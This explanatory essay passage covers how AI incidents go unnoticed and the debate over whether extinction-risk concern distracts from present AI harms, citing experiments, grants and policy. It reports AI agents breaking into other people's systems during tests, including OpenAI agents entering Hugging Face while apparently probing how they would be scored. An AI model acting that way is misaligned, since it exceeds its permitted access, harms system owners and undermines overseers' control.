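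People also have to notice a bounded failure before they can learn from it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models got into other people's systems without permission. All four happened in security tests where a partner had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It didn't notice the fourth, from January, until August, when it was collecting transcripts for METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

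The fourth case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In March, METR (2026) had agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by that model was very low, and had said its confidence rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without major incidents. The January incident took place in a test, so METR's statement may have been accurate. But Anthropic's record of what its models had done was incomplete for seven months, and anyone who treats a lack of recorded incidents as evidence of safety should allow for such gaps.

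Companies can also miss warnings they designed themselves. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's models were close to automating AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If it is unclear whether a threshold has been crossed even when outsiders have extensive access to the evidence, a company can't count on that threshold to show when to stop relying on trial and error.

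A lesson learned at one company doesn't automatically reach the others. Within a year of the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators founded an institute to share what they learned. AI companies have nothing as thorough. Cotra says they learn about each other's safety work mainly from public reports, which usually lack the detail engineers would need to copy it. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team for METR in August 2026, thinks it is partly luck that Anthropic has not had an incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. He expects much worse if companies keep up their pace without putting more weight on safety (*Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, 2026).

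Warnings have at least changed what some people are willing to do. No leading company joined the pause proposed in 2023, but after the incidents of 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training. OpenAI's pauses lasted about two weeks or less, so they are weak evidence that companies would stop for years if they had to. In September, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "Rogue AI", where METR's president testified about patterns across the industry and how to anticipate the next incident (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

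Mowshowitz suggests that people's view of Anthropic depends on how hard they think the problem is. If it mainly requires competence and care, the company runs some things poorly but could fix them. If it requires much more, the outlook is "rather grim for everyone". To gather evidence on how hard the problem is, developers could correct a fault in one model, publish an estimate of how often the next, more capable model will show it, and then check the estimate in situations that the model is unlikely to recognise as tests. Accurate forecasts over several generations would be good evidence that lessons carry over at least one step further. A developer whose forecasts kept failing would have grounds to stop while the surprises were still small.

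## Whether a separate priority for extinction takes attention from present harms

Many critics of the extinction argument say that money, attention and political will are limited, so giving extinction its own priority takes some of them away from people whom AI is already harming. They say that work such as checking whether safety methods carry over from one model to the next is crowding out work such as auditing hiring software, which also takes money and skilled people.

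The claim that a separate priority for extinction takes attention from present harms is hard to check, because nobody can observe how much attention those harms would have received otherwise. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 articles a year on the dangers of AI, 90 about present harms and 10 about extinction. After a scare it runs 200, including 80 about extinction. The share about present harms has fallen from 90% to 60%, but their number has risen from 90 to 120. If the paper would have run 150 articles about present harms without the scare, coverage of extinction displaced 30 of them. If it would still have run 90, the scare added 30. Both sides can therefore cite the same coverage.

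### The charge in 2023

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the day it appeared, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They accepted that recent progress might have raised the chance that a future system would kill everyone, but they thought a global priority had to be urgent as well as important. They believed that most signatories expected runaway AI only after an unpredictable scientific advance. Existing systems, they argued, were already causing harm that people could reduce immediately.

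Lazar and colleagues also argued that if the industry leaders who had signed thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments, and that if they didn't think so, other dangers were more pressing. They added that a "rogue human" using AI could do whatever people feared from a rogue AI, and much sooner. They also warned that the rules the companies proposed would strengthen those companies.

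A danger's urgency depends partly on how long people need to prepare for it. An asteroid due in 2060 would be urgent now if deflecting it took thirty years. The expected timing has also changed since 2023, and Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. This weakens the argument that present harms are more urgent, but it makes the dilemma harder, because the companies are still building AI.

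*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argued that sixty years without self-improving or strategically misaligned AI should make people more sceptical that a catastrophe would come soon, and that lost jobs, bias and concentrated power needed governance first. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which makes the sixty-year record less reassuring.

Lazar and colleagues asked why anyone should trust people to manage future dangers from AI if those people won't do the hard work of managing existing ones. This is their best argument, and it doesn't depend on timing. They wanted extreme risks to be part of the conversation without dominating it, and they wanted institutions that could reduce present harms and adapt to new ones.

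### Gebru's version in 2026

Timnit Gebru, who now runs an independent research institute, renewed the charge after the Hugging Face break-in. Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) summarises an interview in which she said that executives advertise their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" instead of discussing their faults. She said they were lobbying for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws. She called this "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control over the officials who are supposed to supervise it. Two days earlier, several of these executives had signed voluntary safety standards at the White House.

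She went further in an interview with The Paper, a Chinese news site. 东方财富网 (Eastmoney) reprinted it in October 2026 under a headline warning companies not to use "runaway models" as an excuse. She said the break-in happened because OpenAI's researchers trained models to exploit security flaws and then tested them without isolating them properly, so the models did what they had been trained to do. She argued that calling this an escape by a superpowerful AI makes an incompetent company look impressive and leaves less room to discuss data centres' use of water, the copying of writers' and artists' work, and the effects of chatbots on children.

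Moskovitz (2026) quotes Gebru telling WIRED that when a bridge collapses, people ask who built it so badly, not why it decided to fall. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, similarly calls it "convenient" for OpenAI to attribute intent to its models in AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*. Houser (2026), in *The Other AIs*, calls superintelligence the ultimate "accountability sink", the writer Dan Davies's term for something that lets people pass on blame until it disappears.

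Gebru and Khlaaf are right that OpenAI was responsible, but a company can be to blame even if its machine acted on its own. Under the common law, someone who keeps a tiger is generally liable for any injury it causes, however careful they were, because everyone knows that tigers are dangerous. If AI agents can act in ways their makers didn't intend, that is a reason for stricter liability. Unlike a bridge, OpenAI's agents seem to have been trying to find out how they would be scored. Engineers need to know that, and the bridge comparison leaves it out. Better isolation would have prevented the break-in, but someone still has to find out why the agents behaved as they did.

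Gebru also told The Paper that talk of a "machine god" leads people to trust AI with decisions it can't handle, such as assessing military intelligence. If so, extinction talk would cause present harm directly, as well as distracting people from other present harms. Yet someone who hears that AI may turn on its makers might trust it less. Gebru gives no measurement of either effect.

### Motives and effects

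Much of this criticism is about motives. *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball) complains that the industry has set the terms of the debate and that journalists rarely ask where its warnings come from. In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, Gebru told Duran (2026) that AI companies had been stepping up the rhetoric because they wanted to sell shares and win defence contracts, and were now using it as an excuse to put off the share sales. This explanation is hard to test because it fits both selling shares and not selling them, though a company might well use one story for both purposes.

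Even a proven motive wouldn't show that the danger is unreal. A man who sells smoke alarms gains if you believe your wiring is faulty, but it may still be faulty, so it makes sense to ask an electrician. Similarly, the companies' interests are a good reason to discount their estimates and look for independent evidence. Gebru asks people who leave AI companies with warnings to publish their data and let other researchers check it, which is reasonable when they can.

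People who worry about extinction don't all have the same interest, either. Brauner and Chan, who helped prepare the 2023 statement and collect signatures, point out in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that most of the signatories were academics who didn't work for industry. Gebru recalls asking Elon Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI when climate change was the existential risk. He answered that climate change would not kill everyone, but AI could. She thinks billionaires dwell on such dangers because they are too privileged to imagine anything else attacking them. That may explain Musk's interest in the question, but it doesn't address the difference he saw between the two risks.

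Evidence can test claims about the effects of extinction talk. Swoboda and colleagues list four effects that critics attribute to it: more hype and investment, executives dominating policy debates while calling for self-regulation, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians legislating for future systems. For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

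Funding for generative AI, for example, nearly octupled from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. Tobacco and energy companies gained influence over policy while playing down the dangers of their products. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction charge is largely unsupported, though they accept that some distraction is possible. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development, and this is a reason to check their evidence too.

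### What alarming headlines do to readers

The best experimental evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The table shows how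 the existential headlines changed the average ratings.

| Rating | First experiment | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses and corrected for multiple testing, because with that many tests, three or four would probably look significant at the usual 5% level even if the headlines had no effect. After the correction, only the estimates of +0.28, +0.25 and +0.18 were clearly different from zero. The headlines made people more worried about existential harm and, in the first experiment, about immediate harm as well.

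The fall of 0.42 is the only result in the table that suggests distraction. It narrowly missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051), so it would be wrong to ignore it. But it is under 5% of the scale's range, and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. In that experiment, participants in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

These results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. They are much weaker evidence about budgets, because a foundation has to divide its money between causes, whereas a participant can rate every danger highly. In Coleman and colleagues' surveys, extinction did much better when people judged it by itself than when they ranked it against other issues. A minister who has heard about extinction for three years may also react differently from someone who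 has just read five headlines.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not against distraction in funding, expertise or regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

### Laws, searches and grants

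Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on Grunewald, who in 2023 looked for signs of distraction in new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants, and the history of environmentalism.

President Biden's executive order on AI came in October 2023, after months of publicity about extinction. It still covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Joy Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Britain's AI Safety Summit, held days later, better supports the critics' claim that concern about extinction takes attention from present harms. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said national governments and existing international processes were better placed to address the other harms.

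After allowing for general interest in AI, Grunewald estimated that a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk increased searches for Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, by 0.3 standard deviations and reduced searches about copyright by the same amount. There was no clear effect on searches about most topics. These estimates are reliable only if nothing else, such as a big lawsuit, affected both searches about existential risk and searches about the other topics, and Grunewald considered them weak evidence. On Twitter, AI ethics advocates seem to have gained followers faster during and after the publicity about extinction.

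Grants for work on current harms also grew. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021, or $114,000 a year, and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, or about $443,000 a year. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for such work.

The parallel with environmentalism is weak evidence at best that a separate priority for extinction wouldn't take attention from present harms. Rich countries began to worry about climate change after getting air pollution under better control, and poor countries never forgot about air pollution. But both could be true even if climate change had taken some attention from air pollution.

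This evidence makes a sudden collapse in support for AI ethics very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a smaller loss. As with the newspaper, the grants might have grown even faster if nobody had mentioned extinction, and 2023 was too early to see slower changes in what foundations supported.

Later legislation also gives no sign that lawmakers stopped paying attention to present harms. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because he thought it overlooked smaller models. After the alarm of September 2026, Houser was glad that more lawmakers were talking seriously about regulation, though she thinks the industry benefits from such scares. States and cities were taking new action, while a bipartisan safety bill had stalled in Congress. A safety bill may not help a tenant whom software has wrongly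 rejected, but New York City's law on hiring algorithms is weak for reasons unrelated to talk of extinction.

The conference papers Roytburg and Miller studied are split almost equally between AI ethics and AI safety, a more even division than the dispute over attention suggests. However, totals for the whole period don't show whether either field was gaining at the other's expense.

Grunewald came to doubt that the question was important, reasoning that people who agreed on how likely and how large each danger was would have little reason to argue about distraction. It would therefore be better, on this view, to discuss the dangers themselves. This is largely right about the public debate, but two people who agree about the dangers can still disagree about which one money would do more to reduce.

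### Pursuing both

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price replies to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. He asks why people shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks, and about the connections between them.

Brauner and Chan describe some causes that present harms and extinction risk share. One is that engineers don't know how to build systems that reliably do what people intend. An American health system used software meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but the software measured need by past spending. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients, the software underestimated how ill they were. People who fear extinction worry about the same kind of mistake in a far more powerful system. Another shared cause is the pressure to deploy AI quickly, with little accountability. The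 Dutch tax authority used AI-generated risk profiles in the name of efficiency, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, and pushed them into poverty.

Brauner and Chan propose four measures that would help with both present harms and extinction risk: democratic oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, meaningful human control over critical decisions, and more spending on safety and social impacts relative to capabilities. An auditor who can inspect a company's models for racial bias might also find signs that the models are evading control.

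Brauner and Chan acknowledge that the overlap has limits. Removing prejudice from training data may do little to prevent a takeover, and a researcher who spends a year looking for hidden goals in a language model can't spend that year on welfare software. Shared measures reduce conflict over laws more than over people's time.

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, recommend managing AI risks with the methods companies use to manage very different risks together. A chemical company, for example, has to prevent spills this year and prepare for changes that could end its business. Its managers place each risk on a grid by likelihood and impact, then decide whether to tolerate it, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. On Sætra and Danaher's tentative grid, extinction has low likelihood and very high impact,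 while discrimination is extremely likely but has less overall impact. The response to each should be proportionate, and the responses should fit together.

Critics can use the grid to state the distraction charge in a form their opponents can answer. They can say that attention is scarce and that others give extinction too much weight. The two sides might then agree to acknowledge the risk of extinction but tolerate it for now, or find that regulators have time for both extinction and present harms. Tolerating a risk for now is sensible only if people can still change their minds later, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt.

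Sætra and Danaher admit that some critics would refuse to use the grid. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres link the focus on existential risk to an ideology with roots in eugenics, and the linguist Emily Bender has said that its advocates are not natural allies of people working on present harms. For these critics, choosing which risks to put on the grid is a political act. Sætra and Danaher therefore want people to judge the size of a risk separately from the effects of talking about it. They suggest that people who disagree about the size of a risk might still cooperate on audits or on limits to military AI.

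Autonomous weapons are a good example. Buolamwini supports a ban, and Brauner and Chan want people to avoid such uses of AI. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind over autonomous weapons, said in September 2026 that extinction mattered more, so ranking extinction first evidently didn't stop Turner from giving up a job over another danger.

### The next dollar

Even if extinction is a distinct kind of problem, whether it should get the next dollar depends on what that dollar would achieve. That in turn depends on how much others have already spent and whether anyone knows how to reduce the risk.

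Suppose a foundation could spend $10 million either on audits of hospital software that would save 50 lives or on research that would slightly reduce the risk of extinction. The researchers take up the most promising projects first, so each additional grant achieves less. The figures in the table are invented and count only the 8.2 billion people now alive.

| Already spent on extinction risk | Risk removed by the next $10 million | Expected lives saved |
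| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 in 10 million | 820 |
| $100 million | 1 in 100 million | 82 |
| $1 billion | 1 in a billion | 8 |

The foundation should choose the research in the first two rows and the audits in the third, although extinction is equally distinct in every row. If nobody knew how to reduce the risk, the last column would contain only zeros and the foundation should always choose the audits. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence can therefore support either choice, because it may mean that the field badly needs more researchers or that more researchers would achieve little.

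Counting future generations can change the answer, depending on how many people they will include. Adding four billion future lives, based on Thorstad's assumption of a 20% risk per century, raises the third row only from 8 to about 12. Adding Bostrom's 10^16 raises it to ten million, and the hospital patients would then have to wait until researchers had almost nothing useful left to do. Critics have good reason to fear setting priorities this way, whatever has happened to budgets so far. Someone who rejects adding up harms would not accept the table at all.

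The effect also depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. A donor who gives to AI safety instead of malaria nets takes nothing from AI ethics, though people at risk of malaria may lose a great deal. But if a government pays for safety research by cutting the office that investigates discriminatory software, the critics are right that the research takes money from work on present harms.
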